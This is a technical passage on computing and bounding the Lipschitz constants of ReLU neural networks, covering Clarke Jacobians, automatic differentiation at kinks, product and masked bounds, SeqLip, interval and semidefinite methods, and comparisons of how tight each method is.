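The network usually has no derivative on a boundary between regions, so Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem in terms of the Clarke generalised Jacobian, which is a set of matrices. At an input x, this set is the convex hull (all weighted averages) of the limits of Jacobians along sequences of differentiable inputs that converge to x. For ReLU at zero, the limits are 0 and 1, so the set is the interval [0, 1].

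The Clarke set is easy to find for a piecewise affine function, because the only possible limits are the Jacobians of the regions that touch x. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) proves that, for scalar outputs, the Clarke set at x is the convex hull of those regions' gradients. At the point (1, 0) of the seven-region network, these gradients are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the Clarke set is the triangle with those corners.

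Including the boundaries this way doesn't change the Lipschitz constant. A norm is convex, as Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021) note in *LipBaB*, so over a convex hull it is largest at a corner, and the corners are Jacobians of actual regions. In the triangle, the largest norm is √2, at (1, 1). Nazarov and colleagues prove that the boundaries can be left out for a wide class of functions that includes ReLU networks, because on an open convex set the Jacobians at inputs where the function is differentiable are enough.

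The general theorem is harder to prove than the piecewise affine one because a Lipschitz function can lack a derivative at every point of a segment, and there may be no neighbouring affine map to use instead. Jordan and Dimakis use Rademacher's theorem, which states that a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, to show that nearby differentiable points are at least as steep, up to an arbitrarily small error.

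### What automatic differentiation returns on a boundary

Software computes Jacobians by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. The result depends on the program as well as on the function it computes. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) describes this as a gap between practice and theory, because the output need not belong to the Clarke set at nonsmooth points.

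For the identity function written as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), PyTorch returns a derivative of 2 instead of 1 at x = 0, where both ReLUs have their kinks. If the chain rule uses slope s for ReLU(x) and t for ReLU(−x), it returns 2 − s − t. The true slopes are s = 1 and t = 0 to the right of zero, and s = 0 and t = 1 to the left, so the derivative is 1 on both sides. PyTorch uses s = t = 0, which is the derivative for an activation pattern that no region has, since the two neurons are never both off on either side of zero. With s and t between 0 and 1, the chain rule could return anything from 0 to 2, while the Clarke set contains only 1.

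Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, distinguish this error from a second kind, in which the function has no derivative and the software returns a value outside the Clarke set. For example, ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x) has slope ½ to the left of zero and 1 to the right, but TensorFlow and PyTorch return 0 at the kink.

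A computed slope that is too small at one point does little harm to an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, since nearby inputs give the true slope. One that is too large is worse, because the largest Jacobian norm in a sample is supposed to be a lower bound on the constant. In the identity example, a sample that includes x = 0 would give a "lower bound" of 2 on a constant of 1. A method that allows every slope between 0 and 1 at a kink still produces a valid upper bound, because the Clarke set of a composition lies within the set that the chain rule generates. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the two sets are not equal in general, so the bound may be too high.

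Although the boundaries have zero volume, every number a computer can represent could still lie on one, because there are only finitely many such numbers and any finite set also has zero volume. Lee and colleagues construct an affine function of one variable, written with ReLUs, for which automatic differentiation returns an arbitrarily chosen wrong slope at every number the machine can represent. That program is artificial, and Splittgerber considers the chance of hitting a boundary at random very small for ordinary networks.

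Lee and colleagues also prove that if every neuron has its own bias, automatic differentiation with respect to the weights and biases gives the true derivative wherever one exists and a member of the Clarke set elsewhere. This result does not hold for derivatives with respect to the input, which a Lipschitz constant needs. In the identity example, automatic differentiation still gives the wrong input derivative at 0 when each ReLU has its own bias, set to zero.

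If no neuron receives exactly zero at an input, all the slopes in the product formula are correct there. *TorchLean* (2026), which proves the correctness of backpropagation in the proof assistant Lean, explicitly requires this condition for ReLU and leaves the kinks for later work.

### General position

Jordan and Dimakis give a condition on the network that removes the problem at every input. Each neuron has a set of inputs at which it receives exactly zero. A network with d-dimensional inputs is in general position if, for every k neurons, the intersection of their sets is a finite union of polyhedra of dimension d − k. One neuron's set must therefore have dimension d − 1, like a bent hyperplane, and no d + 1 of the sets may share a point. The identity example breaks this rule because its input is one-dimensional and two neurons both receive zero at x = 0.

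In a general-position network, an input where exactly k neurons receive zero touches 2^k regions, one for each way of setting those neurons on or off. Jordan and Dimakis prove this by induction. They remove the deepest of the k neurons, which leaves 2^(k−1) regions around the input, then show that the removed neuron's boundary cuts each of them in two. So whichever slopes of 0 or 1 the software uses at the kinks, it gets the Jacobian of an actual region. In the identity example, the point 0 touches only two regions instead of four.

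The seven-region network is in general position. At (1, 0), two neurons receive zero input and four regions meet. If the first-layer neuron has slope s and the second-layer neuron has slope t, the chain rule gives the gradient (t, ts). As s and t range from 0 to 1, these gradients fill exactly the triangle found above.

Jordan and Dimakis slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the set of all chain-rule answers always equals the Clarke Jacobian. A counterexample is a network with outputs ReLU(x_1) and ReLU(ReLU(x_1) + x_2), in which neurons that are on near the origin carry values forward where necessary. At the origin, the chain rule gives the matrix with rows (s, 0) and (ts, t), where s and t are the slopes in [0, 1] chosen for the inner and outer ReLU. The Clarke Jacobian includes the average of the matrices for (s, t) = (1, 0) and (0, 1), which has rows (½, 0) and (0,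 ½). The chain rule cannot produce this matrix, because it would need s = t = ½ and ts = 0. The error does not affect the Lipschitz constant, since the two sets have the same corners and the largest norm occurs at a corner.

Almost all networks are in general position. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, for any fixed architecture, the set of exceptional weights and biases has zero volume. In their proof, they add neurons one at a time. A new neuron breaks general position only if its boundary contains a piece of an existing intersection, and almost any change to its bias moves the boundary away. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (2020) reaches a closely related result independently. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) uses a similar condition, under which the hyperplanes of each new layer must also miss the corners of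 existing regions. The weights and biases that meet this condition form an open and dense set, so a network that meets it still does after any sufficiently small change to its weights.

A reviewer of Jordan and Dimakis remarked that the paper does not explain how to check the condition for a particular network, and that adding noise to the weights to reach general position might affect the network's accuracy. The noise can also change the Lipschitz constant. If the identity example becomes 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x − η), with a tiny positive η, the network is in general position and its output changes by at most η. But between −η and 0 both neurons are off, so the slope there really is 2 and the Lipschitz constant has doubled, however small η is.

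"Almost all" also leaves out a common case. If all the hidden biases are zero, as in the original He scheme, every neuron receives exactly zero at the origin, so any such network with more neurons than inputs fails the general position condition. The exact method of Jordan and Dimakis lets a neuron that receives zero be either on or off. If the input set contains the origin, the method would admit all 2^(LN) patterns at that point, including many that correspond to no region, and could report too large a constant. The maximum over regions is still correct for these networks, because it doesn't depend on general position. The method of Bhowmick and colleagues doesn't exceed this maximum, because it defines each region with strict inequalities, so no neuron in a fully decided region receives exactly zero.

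## Multiplying layer norms: the simplest bound and where it loses accuracy

The largest regional constant gives the exact Lipschitz constant, but a network may have far too many regions to list. The product bound avoids listing them by multiplying the operator norms of the weight matrices. It takes little computation and is always valid, but it can exceed the true constant by an arbitrarily large factor.

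### Why the product is an upper bound

The bound rests on two facts. For any matrices A and B and any vector v,

‖ABv‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖Bv‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖ ‖v‖,

so the norm of a matrix product is at most the product of the norms. A mask only replaces some coordinates with zero, so it cannot lengthen a vector, and its norm is at most 1. Applying both facts to the regional Jacobian gives

‖W_(L+1) D_L W_L ... D_1 W_1‖ ≤ ‖W_(L+1)‖ ‖W_L‖ ... ‖W_1‖.

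The right-hand side contains no masks. It therefore bounds the constant of every region at once, and with it the global constant.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trace this bound to Szegedy and colleagues. Their algorithm, AutoLip, extends it to any function that a program computes in differentiable steps. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the bound needs a sum as well as a product. A block x + φ(x) has Lipschitz constant at most 1 + Lip(φ), and Luo and colleagues prove a general version that sums the products along all paths from input to output.

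For Euclidean length, the power method computes each layer's norm. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by WᵀW and rescales it until it points in the direction that W stretches most. The matrix of a convolution is often too large to write down, so Scaman and Virmaux obtain WᵀWx as the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖², where f is the layer. The power method approaches the norm from below, because W stretches no vector by a factor greater than its norm. If the method stops early, the product of the estimated norms can be slightly too small to be a certified bound.

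Pooling layers can also contribute a factor. Max-pooling has constant 1 if its blocks do not overlap. Avant and Morgansen (2021) prove in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* that if the blocks overlap, the Euclidean constant is √n, where n is the largest number of blocks that share an input. With 3-by-3 blocks that move two pixels at a time, one pixel can lie in four blocks, so the constant is 2. Scaman and Virmaux list the constant as 1 for max-pooling in general.

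### Masks, directions, regions and scaling

The product bound is sometimes exact. If each of the L hidden layers has the matrix 2I (twice the identity), the output matrix is I and all biases are zero, the network doubles a positive input L times. Its Lipschitz constant and product bound are both 2^L. Four small examples show how the bound can exceed the constant.

The absolute value is |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so W_1 is the column (1, −1) and W_2 is the row (1, 1). Each has norm √2, so the product is 2, while the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The product is too large because it leaves out the ReLU masks. For positive x only the first neuron is on, and deleting the other neuron's weights leaves a single 1 in each matrix. The norms then multiply to 1, and the same happens for negative x.

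The product of layer norms can be loose even where no mask zeroes a coordinate. Let the hidden layers alternate between diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2), where diag(a, b) multiplies the first coordinate by a and the second by b. The output matrix is again I and the biases are zero. Every hidden layer has norm 2, so the product is 2^L. But each layer shrinks the direction that the previous one stretched. If L is even, an input with positive coordinates comes out unchanged and the true constant is 1. The network built from 2I has the same layer norms but a true constant of 2^L, so any formula that uses only the layer norms gives both networks the same value.

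In a third network, different layers are steep on different regions. Let

y = 10 ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and f(x) = ReLU(y) − 10 ReLU(−y).

The first step has slope 10 for positive x and slope 1 for negative x. The second has slope 1 for positive y and slope 10 for negative y. Since x and y have the same sign, f(x) = 10x, and its Lipschitz constant is 10. Multiplying the steepest slope of each step gives 100, although no input has the steepest slope in both steps. The product of the three matrix norms is even larger, 202, because it also ignores the masks.

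The last source of error is the choice of weights used to represent the function. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). For |x|, rescaling one of the two neurons this way changes the matrices to (c, −1) and (1/c, 1). The product of their norms becomes c + 1/c, which is 2 at c = 1 and 10.1 at c = 10. Two sets of weights for the same function can therefore have product bounds that differ by any factor. Luo and colleagues point to recent bounds by Gonon and colleagues that do not change under rescaling. A simple quantity with this property is the sum, over all paths through the network, of the absolute product of the weights on the path. For |x|, this sum is 2 for every c.

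### Keeping the masks

Applying a mask twice has the same effect as applying it once, so D_l = D_l D_l. Each mask in the Jacobian can therefore go to both of its neighbours:

J = (W_(L+1) D_L) (D_L W_L D_(L−1)) ... (D_2 W_2 D_1) (D_1 W_1).

The product of the norms of these bracketed matrices is the masked product. It is at least ‖J‖, because the brackets multiply to J. It never exceeds the product bound, because

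‖D_l W_l D_(l−1)‖ ≤ ‖D_l‖ ‖W_l‖ ‖D_(l−1)‖ ≤ ‖W_l‖.

In other words, deleting rows and columns cannot increase a matrix's norm.

The network ReLU(3x_1) − ReLU(4x_1 + 5x_2) from the opening section has a product bound of 9.49 and a true constant of 6.40. Its regions compare as follows.

| Neurons that are on | Masked product | Regional constant |
|---|---|---|
| both | 9.49 | 5.10 |
| first only | 3 | 3 |
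| second only | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

The masked product is exact on three of the four regions. In the fourth, both neurons are on, so the mask deletes nothing, and the error comes only from a mismatch in direction. W_1 stretches most towards (3, 9), but the output row (1, −1) responds most to vectors whose coordinates have opposite signs. A global bound has to take the largest entry in the column, which is again 9.49. Masking also leaves the global bound unchanged in any other network that has a region with every neuron on.

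Masked products still depend on scaling. The function ReLU(x) + ReLU(x) has slope 2 where both neurons are on. Rescaling one neuron by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the masked product from 2 to 10.1. Computing the masked product separately for each region avoids multiplying large layer norms from different regions, but it requires a list of the regions.

### Deleting the neurons that stay off

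In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) avoid the list by using one set of masks for a whole ball of inputs. They compute an upper limit on the number entering each neuron. If the limit is zero or less, the neuron is off throughout the ball, and they delete its row from one weight matrix and its column from the next. They keep all other neurons, whether always on or undecided. The product of the norms of the reduced matrices bounds the Jacobian's norm on every region that meets the ball, and therefore the local Lipschitz constant.

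In the two-neuron network, the second neuron's pre-activation is −1 at the input (1, −1) and changes by at most √41 per unit of distance. The neuron therefore stays off in any ball around that input with radius up to 1/√41, or about 0.156, where the bound of 3 is exact. In a slightly larger ball, the neuron can be on or off. The true constant rises to 5.10, but the bound rises to 9.49.

The method therefore works best when many neurons are off around each data point, so Huang and colleagues train networks to have this property. They cap each ReLU at a learned maximum, so that a neuron is also constant when its input stays above the cap, and they add a penalty that favours constant neurons. After this training, they could remove more than 45% of the rows and columns.

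Avant and Morgansen give partial credit to undecided neurons. Consider a layer ReLU(Ax + b) and a ball of radius ε around a central input. If neuron i receives y_i at the centre and has weight row a_i, it receives at most

ȳ_i = y_i + ε‖a_i‖

anywhere in the ball. Avant and Morgansen assign it the factor

r_i = (ReLU(ȳ_i) − ReLU(y_i)) / (ȳ_i − y_i).

Each neuron's factor is 1 if the neuron is on at the centre, 0 if it stays off, and between 0 and 1 if it is off at the centre but can switch on. The bound for the layer is ‖RAD‖, where R is the diagonal matrix of these factors and D deletes inputs already known to be zero. The layer's output therefore stays within ε‖RAD‖ of its central value, and this distance is the radius for the next layer. Multiplying the layer bounds gives a bound for the network.

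This bound compares each input in the ball only with the centre, while the local constant defined earlier compares every pair of inputs. For a single ReLU with centre −1 and ε = 2, the inputs run from −3 to 1. The factor is ½, since the output rises by 1 over a distance of 2, but the local Lipschitz constant is 1 because the slope between 0 and 1 is 1. Comparing with the centre is enough to show that no input in the ball is classified differently from the central input. Rounding every fractional factor up to 1 gives a bound that holds for all pairs, which is a product of the kind Huang and colleagues use.

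The calculation took Avant and Morgansen 16 seconds for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and 52 minutes for the larger VGG-16. For one test image and a small MNIST network, they could rule out a change of label for perturbations up to length 0.052, compared with 0.00051 using the product bound. For a CIFAR-10 network, the lengths were 0.0042 and 0.00039. The advantage disappears as the ball grows, because fewer neurons stay off throughout it.

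### SeqLip

None of these methods accounts for misalignment between the directions that different layers stretch most. Scaman and Virmaux's second algorithm, SeqLip, does so for neighbouring layers. It uses the singular value decomposition W_l = U_l Σ_l V_lᵀ. The columns of V_l are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U_l are the output directions to which W_l sends them, and the diagonal matrix Σ_l holds the stretch along each. The product bound is exact only if each mask turns the most-stretched output direction of one layer into the most-stretched input direction of the next. A mask usually cannot do this because it can only set coordinates to zero.

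SeqLip splits each Σ_l in the middle of the network into two copies of its square root and gives one to each side. The Jacobian then falls into L groups with one mask each. For hidden layer l, SeqLip computes

F_l = max ‖S_(l+1) V_(l+1)ᵀ D U_l S_l‖ over all masks D,

where S_l is Σ_l for the first and last weight matrices and √Σ_l for the rest. The bound is the product of the F_l, and it never exceeds the product bound. Treating the layers separately means trying 2^N masks L times instead of 2^(LN) combinations.

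For |x|, SeqLip gives the exact value of 1. With both neurons on, their contributions to the slope cancel, and with only one on, the slope is 1 or −1. For the alternating diagonal layers, SeqLip gives 2 for every even L, instead of 2^L. However, the maximum includes masks that no input produces. For example, ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) is flat between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 elsewhere. Its two neurons are never on together, but SeqLip includes that case and gives 2.

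Scaman and Virmaux also estimated how much SeqLip can improve on the product of layer norms. Suppose that each matrix stretches one random direction far more than the rest. The best mask keeps the coordinates where the directions of adjacent matrices have the same sign. In a wide layer, their overlap is then close to 1/π, so SeqLip's bound is smaller than the product by a factor of about π per hidden layer, which would be about 100 for four hidden layers.

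Their trained networks gained much less. These were ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained on a function of two inputs. With so few inputs, gradients computed on a fine grid can come close to the true Lipschitz constant.

| Hidden layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Largest gradient on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 4 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| 6 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
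| 9 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

With nine hidden layers, the SeqLip bound was about 8 times smaller than the product of the layer norms, whereas in the ideal case it would be π^9, or about 30,000, times smaller. The SeqLip bound was still 144 times as large as the steepest gradient on the grid.

Trying every mask is practical only up to about 20 neurons per layer. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux search for the worst mask by gradient ascent, and for very large matrices they keep only the leading 200 singular directions. The search can miss the worst mask and give too small a value, so the result is an estimate, not a certified upper bound. In cases small enough to check, the estimate was within 1% of the exact SeqLip value.

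### The absolute value as a test case

A loose bound does more harm when it is used in training. Many methods keep a network's constant below a limit by restricting the norm of each layer, but this also excludes networks whose true constant is well below the limit. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, proved for the largest-coordinate norm that a ReLU network with a product bound below 2 cannot represent |x|, whose constant is 1.

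The variation in a function's slope along a line can be measured by adding all the changes in slope to the absolute slopes at the two far ends. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4. For a straight line of slope s, the total is 2|s|. ReLU never increases this total, and a weighted sum of functions has at most the weighted sum of their totals, using the absolute values of the weights. Each layer can therefore multiply the largest total by at most its norm, so a network with product bound k has a total of at most 2k. A network that computes |x| must then have k ≥ 2. The product bound must be larger for functions with more turns. A zigzag with slopes 1 and −1 and m turning points has a total of 2m + 2, so its product bound must be at least m + 1, although its Lipschitz constant is still 1.

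Huster and colleagues extend the result to Euclidean length by stating that a matrix's Euclidean norm is at most its largest-coordinate norm. This is false in general, because the column (1, 1) has Euclidean norm √2 and largest-coordinate norm 1. The limit of 2 does hold for one hidden layer. Let w_i and a_i be the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron i. The neurons that are on for large positive x must together produce slope 1, and those on for large negative x must together produce slope −1, so the products |a_i w_i| add up to at least 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two matrix norms is at least that sum.

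Deeper networks can compute |x| with a product of layer norms below 2. One such network maps x to (x, −1.54x), applies three counterclockwise rotations by 30 degrees, with ReLU after each of these four steps, and outputs the last coordinate. For positive x, the first ReLU gives (x, 0), which the rotations turn into (0, x). For negative x, it gives (0, 1.54|x|). Each rotation then makes the first coordinate negative, ReLU sets that coordinate to zero, and after three rotations the second coordinate has shrunk from 1.54|x| to |x|. The rotations and the output row have norm 1, so the product is the norm of (1, −1.54), or about 1.84. With more and smaller rotations, the product approaches √2.

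Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that if every layer of a ReLU network has Euclidean norm at most 1, and the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, then the network is linear. Every layer would have to preserve the gradient's length during backpropagation, and a ReLU layer does this only if every neuron that receives a nonzero gradient is on. In their experiments, norm-constrained ReLU networks kept most neurons on, which made them less able to represent nonlinear functions.

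Anil and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which preserves the length of its input vector. With groups of two, a GroupSort network can compute |x| using the column W_1 = (1, −1)/√2 and the output row (1, −1)/√2. Sorting W_1x with the larger number first gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the output row turns this into |x|. Both matrices have norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant of |x|. Anil and colleagues proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

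Skip connections make it possible to keep ReLU. The block x + 2 ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, although the rule for skip connections only gives a bound of 3. More generally, x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b) has constant at most 1 if τ is positive and τ‖W‖² ≤ 2, because its Jacobian is symmetric with eigenvalues between −1 and 1. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that networks built from such blocks can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

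The limitation applies only to networks trained under a restriction on layer norms. Splittgerber trained unrestricted networks on samples of |x| from 20 random starts and computed their exact Lipschitz constants. The ReLU networks had a mean constant of 1.15 and a mean product bound of 3.12. The GroupSort networks had means of 1.01 and 1.62, with the same average prediction error. Since |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the ReLU networks learned nearly the right steepness, and most of the difference between 3.12 and 1 came from the product bound overestimating their constants.

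Splittgerber made the same comparison on standard datasets, using GroupSort with groups of two.

| Data and hidden layers | Activation | Product bound | Exact constant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 16 and 16 neurons | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.21 | 1.3 |
| Abalone, 16 and 16 neurons | GroupSort | 10.41 | 4.49 | 2.3 |
| Wine quality, 12 and 12 neurons | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.74 | 3.4 |
| Wine quality, 12 and 12 neurons | GroupSort | 3.78 | 2.79 | 1.4 |
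| Bike sharing, 20, 16 and 8 neurons | ReLU | 30,848 | 10,802 | 2.9 |

The product of layer norms was tighter for GroupSort on the wine data but looser on the abalone data. Sorting avoids the loss of accuracy that comes from deleting coordinates, but the direction one layer stretches most can still differ from the direction the next layer stretches most.

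## Certified bounds for a neighbourhood that spans many regions

A ball of inputs can intersect too many regions to list, but the Jacobians of those regions differ only in their masks. Many neurons keep the same state throughout a small ball, so a bound only has to allow for the mask entries that can change. The fastest methods find which neurons can switch inside the ball, then bound every entry of the Jacobian over all remaining possible masks.

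### Which neurons can switch

An affine layer Wx + b maps a box of inputs with centre c and half-widths r, one for each coordinate, into a box with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. This gives each neuron in the first hidden layer a range [l, u] that contains every value it can receive. The neuron is always on if l > 0, always off if u < 0, and undecided otherwise. ReLU turns the range into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], and these ranges form the box for the next layer. For a Euclidean ball of radius ε, the half-widths in the first layer are ε times the lengths of the rows of W_1.

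The ranges always contain the true values, but they can be too wide. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a third receives their sum minus 1.5. Each of the first two outputs lies between 0 and 1, so the computed range for the third neuron's input is [−1.5, 0.5], and the neuron counts as undecided. But its input is actually |x| − 1.5, which is at most −0.5, so the neuron is always off. The computed range is too wide because it allows the first two outputs to both be 1 at the same input, which is impossible. Counting an always-off neuron as undecided makes the final bound looser, but the bound remains valid.

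Linear bounds can preserve the connection between neurons that depend on the same input. On a range [l, u] that contains zero, ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the third neuron is always off. FastLip, the method of *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), takes its ranges from a companion method, Fast-Lin, which encloses each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. Splittgerber keeps exact linear formulas while neurons are decided and introduces a new variable, with its own range, for the output of each undecided neuron.

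### Interval bounds on the Jacobian

The mask entry is 1 for a neuron that is always on, 0 for one that is always off, and the interval [0, 1] for an undecided one. The Jacobian is then a product of matrices with some interval entries. Multiplying an interval [a, b] by an undecided mask entry gives [min(a, 0), max(b, 0)]. Multiplying [a, b] by a weight scales both ends, and swaps them if the weight is negative. Adding intervals adds their lower ends and their upper ends.

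The result is an interval for every entry of the Jacobian, valid on every region that meets the ball. Replacing each interval with the largest absolute value it contains gives a matrix whose norm is a certified upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant. Jordan and Dimakis show that this procedure recovers FastLip. According to the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier method called Certify computed an equivalent quantity for networks with one hidden layer, and FastLip handles several hidden layers.

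Two networks on the interval (−1, 1) show when this works. Both have the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which are undecided and have mask entries s and t.

- ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value. Its derivative is s − t, which lies between −1 and 1, so the bound is 1. This is exact.
- ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is the identity function. Its derivative is s + t, which lies between 0 and 2, so the bound is 2. The true constant is 1.

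At every input except 0, exactly one of the two neurons is on, so s + t = 1. The interval calculation treats the masks as independent and therefore includes the case s = t = 1, which no input produces. Splitting the interval at 0 would leave no undecided neuron on either side and give the exact answer.

With several inputs, the interval bound loses further precision because the entries of the Jacobian share masks. The network ReLU(3x_1) − ReLU(4x_1 + 5x_2) has gradient (3s − 4t, −5t), where s and t are the masks of the first and second neurons. In the ball of radius 0.2 around (1, −1), the first neuron receives 3 ± 0.6 and is always on, while the second receives −1 ± 1.28 and can be on or off. So s = 1, and the entries of the gradient (3 − 4t, −5t) lie in [−1, 3] and [−5, 0]. The interval bound is the length of (3, 5), or 5.83. But the entries can't be 3 and −5 at the same point, because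 the first value requires t = 0 and the second requires t = 1. The true constant is the length of (−1, −5), or 5.10.

The order of multiplication also matters. Let h = ReLU(x) on (−1, 1), and let the network compute ReLU(h + 1) − ReLU(h + 2). Both outer neurons are always on, so the output is always −1 and the Lipschitz constant is 0. FastLip starts at the first layer and bounds each outer neuron's derivative within [0, 1], so the difference lies in [−1, 1] and the resulting bound is 1. Starting at the output gives (1 − 1)s = 0, where s is the derivative of h, but for other networks this order is worse. *RecurJac* (2018) reduces this looseness by using the bounds for all the layers it has already processed when it bounds each new entry. It normally works back from the output. A forward version usually gives slightly tighter bounds but can be much slower.

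Other piecewise-linear layers need different interval matrices. An undecided leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 has the entry [0.1, 1]. For a GroupSort pair whose order can change, the activation matrix is either the identity or the matrix that swaps the two numbers, so all four entries of the interval matrix are [0, 1]. This interval matrix also includes the matrix of four ones, whose Euclidean operator norm is 2, although the identity and the swap both have norm 1.

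### Linear bounds on the derivatives

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) uses linear bounds on the Jacobian as well as on the neurons' values. The method adds the steps of backpropagation to the network's computation and bounds the whole sequence with linear functions.

At an undecided neuron, backpropagation multiplies an incoming derivative g by an unknown number d between 0 and 1. Suppose g lies between a and b, with a < 0 < b. Interval arithmetic gives the range [a, b] for dg, whatever g is. The tightest pair of lines gives

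a(b − g)/(b − a) ≤ dg ≤ b(g − a)/(b − a).

For example, if a = −1 and b = 3, these lines confine dg to [−0.5, 1.5] at g = 1, while the intervals give [−1, 3]. The bounds also remain functions of g, so terms that contain g can cancel in later steps.

In the paper's experiments, this method gave the tightest local constants of any relaxation tested for the largest-coordinate norm, and it was much faster than an exact solver. It doesn't improve the bound of 2 for the identity network. The derivative that reaches each ReLU there is fixed at 1 or −1, so the lines add no information to the intervals.

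### The semidefinite approach

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, bounds the Euclidean constant without bounding each entry of the Jacobian. It compares two inputs. Write Δx for the difference between them, Δy for the difference between their outputs, and Δz_i and Δh_i for the changes in what neuron i receives and sends on. If the activation's slope always lies between α and β, then

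(Δh_i − αΔz_i)(Δh_i − βΔz_i) ≤ 0.

For ReLU, α = 0 and β = 1, so the slope inequality becomes Δh_i(Δh_i − Δz_i) ≤ 0. This means that when the input changes, the output either stays fixed or moves in the same direction by at most the same amount.

LipSDP looks for a positive number F and a non-negative multiplier λ_i for each neuron such that

‖Δx‖² − F‖Δy‖² + Σ λ_i (Δh_i − αΔz_i)(Δh_i − βΔz_i) ≥ 0

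for every choice of Δx and the Δh_i, including choices that no pair of inputs produces. The weight matrices determine Δz_i and Δy from the other changes. For a real pair of inputs the sum is zero or negative, so F‖Δy‖² is at most ‖Δx‖², and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1/√F. The left-hand side is a quadratic expression, so the condition says that its matrix of coefficients has no negative eigenvalue. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, write this matrix out layer by layer. Finding the largest F is a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex optimisation problem.

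The multipliers are what connect the hidden layers to the input. If they were all zero, the Δh_i could be arbitrarily large while Δx was zero, and the condition would fail for any F that matters. For the absolute value, the choice F = 1 and λ_1 = λ_2 = 2 turns the left-hand side into

(Δx − Δh_1 + Δh_2)²,

which is never negative, so the bound is 1. For the identity network, the best choice is F = 1/4 with both multipliers equal to 1, which gives a bound of 2. No multipliers can do better, because each neuron satisfies its slope inequality when both have slope 1. The inequalities do not include the fact that the two neurons are never on together.

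In the ball around (1, −1), the first neuron is always on, so its slope is 1 and only the second neuron needs a multiplier. The condition holds with F = 1/26 and a multiplier of 2/29, which gives a bound of √26, equal to the true Lipschitz constant. Unlike the interval method, the semidefinite condition accounts for how one mask affects both entries of the gradient.

| Network and inputs | Product bound | Interval bound | Semidefinite bound | True constant |
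|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on (−1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on (−1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU(3x_1) − ReLU(4x_1 + 5x_2), radius 0.2 around (1, −1) | 9.49 | 5.83 | 5.10 | 5.10 |

### The fault in the "network" variant

LipSDP has a variant with a separate multiplier for each neuron and a faster one with a single multiplier per layer. Both give valid upper bounds. A third variant, LipSDP-Network, adds multipliers for pairs of neurons, but its bounds can be below the true Lipschitz constant.

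The extra multipliers rely on a false inequality. If two neurons receive z_1 and z_2 at a single input, then ReLU(z_1) − ReLU(z_2) lies between 0 and z_1 − z_2. LipSDP-Network assumes that the same holds for changes between two inputs, so that Δh_1 − Δh_2 lies between 0 and Δz_1 − Δz_2, where h_i = ReLU(z_i). This fails if both neurons receive 1 more at the second input than at the first, and neuron 1 is on at both inputs while neuron 2 is off at both. Then Δz_1 − Δz_2 = 0, but Δh_1 − Δh_2 = 1.

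The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) shows how large the error can be. Both neurons receive the same change in input, so the false inequality implies that their outputs also change equally, which would make the function constant. The program then certifies every positive number as an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The true constant is 1, since the function has slope 1 between 0 and 1.

### How tight the bounds are on small trained networks

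Jordan and Dimakis measured the error of several methods by comparing their results with exact Lipschitz constants. They trained 20 networks to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and tested the methods on boxes of half-width 0.1 around random centres. They also trained networks with ten inputs on synthetic data and bounded their constants over the whole unit cube. They used the ℓ∞ norm on inputs, which is the largest absolute value of any coordinate.

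| Method | Average error, MNIST boxes | Average error, whole cube |
|---|---|---|
| FastLip | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP-Network | +114% | +39% |
| SeqLip | +120% | +99% |
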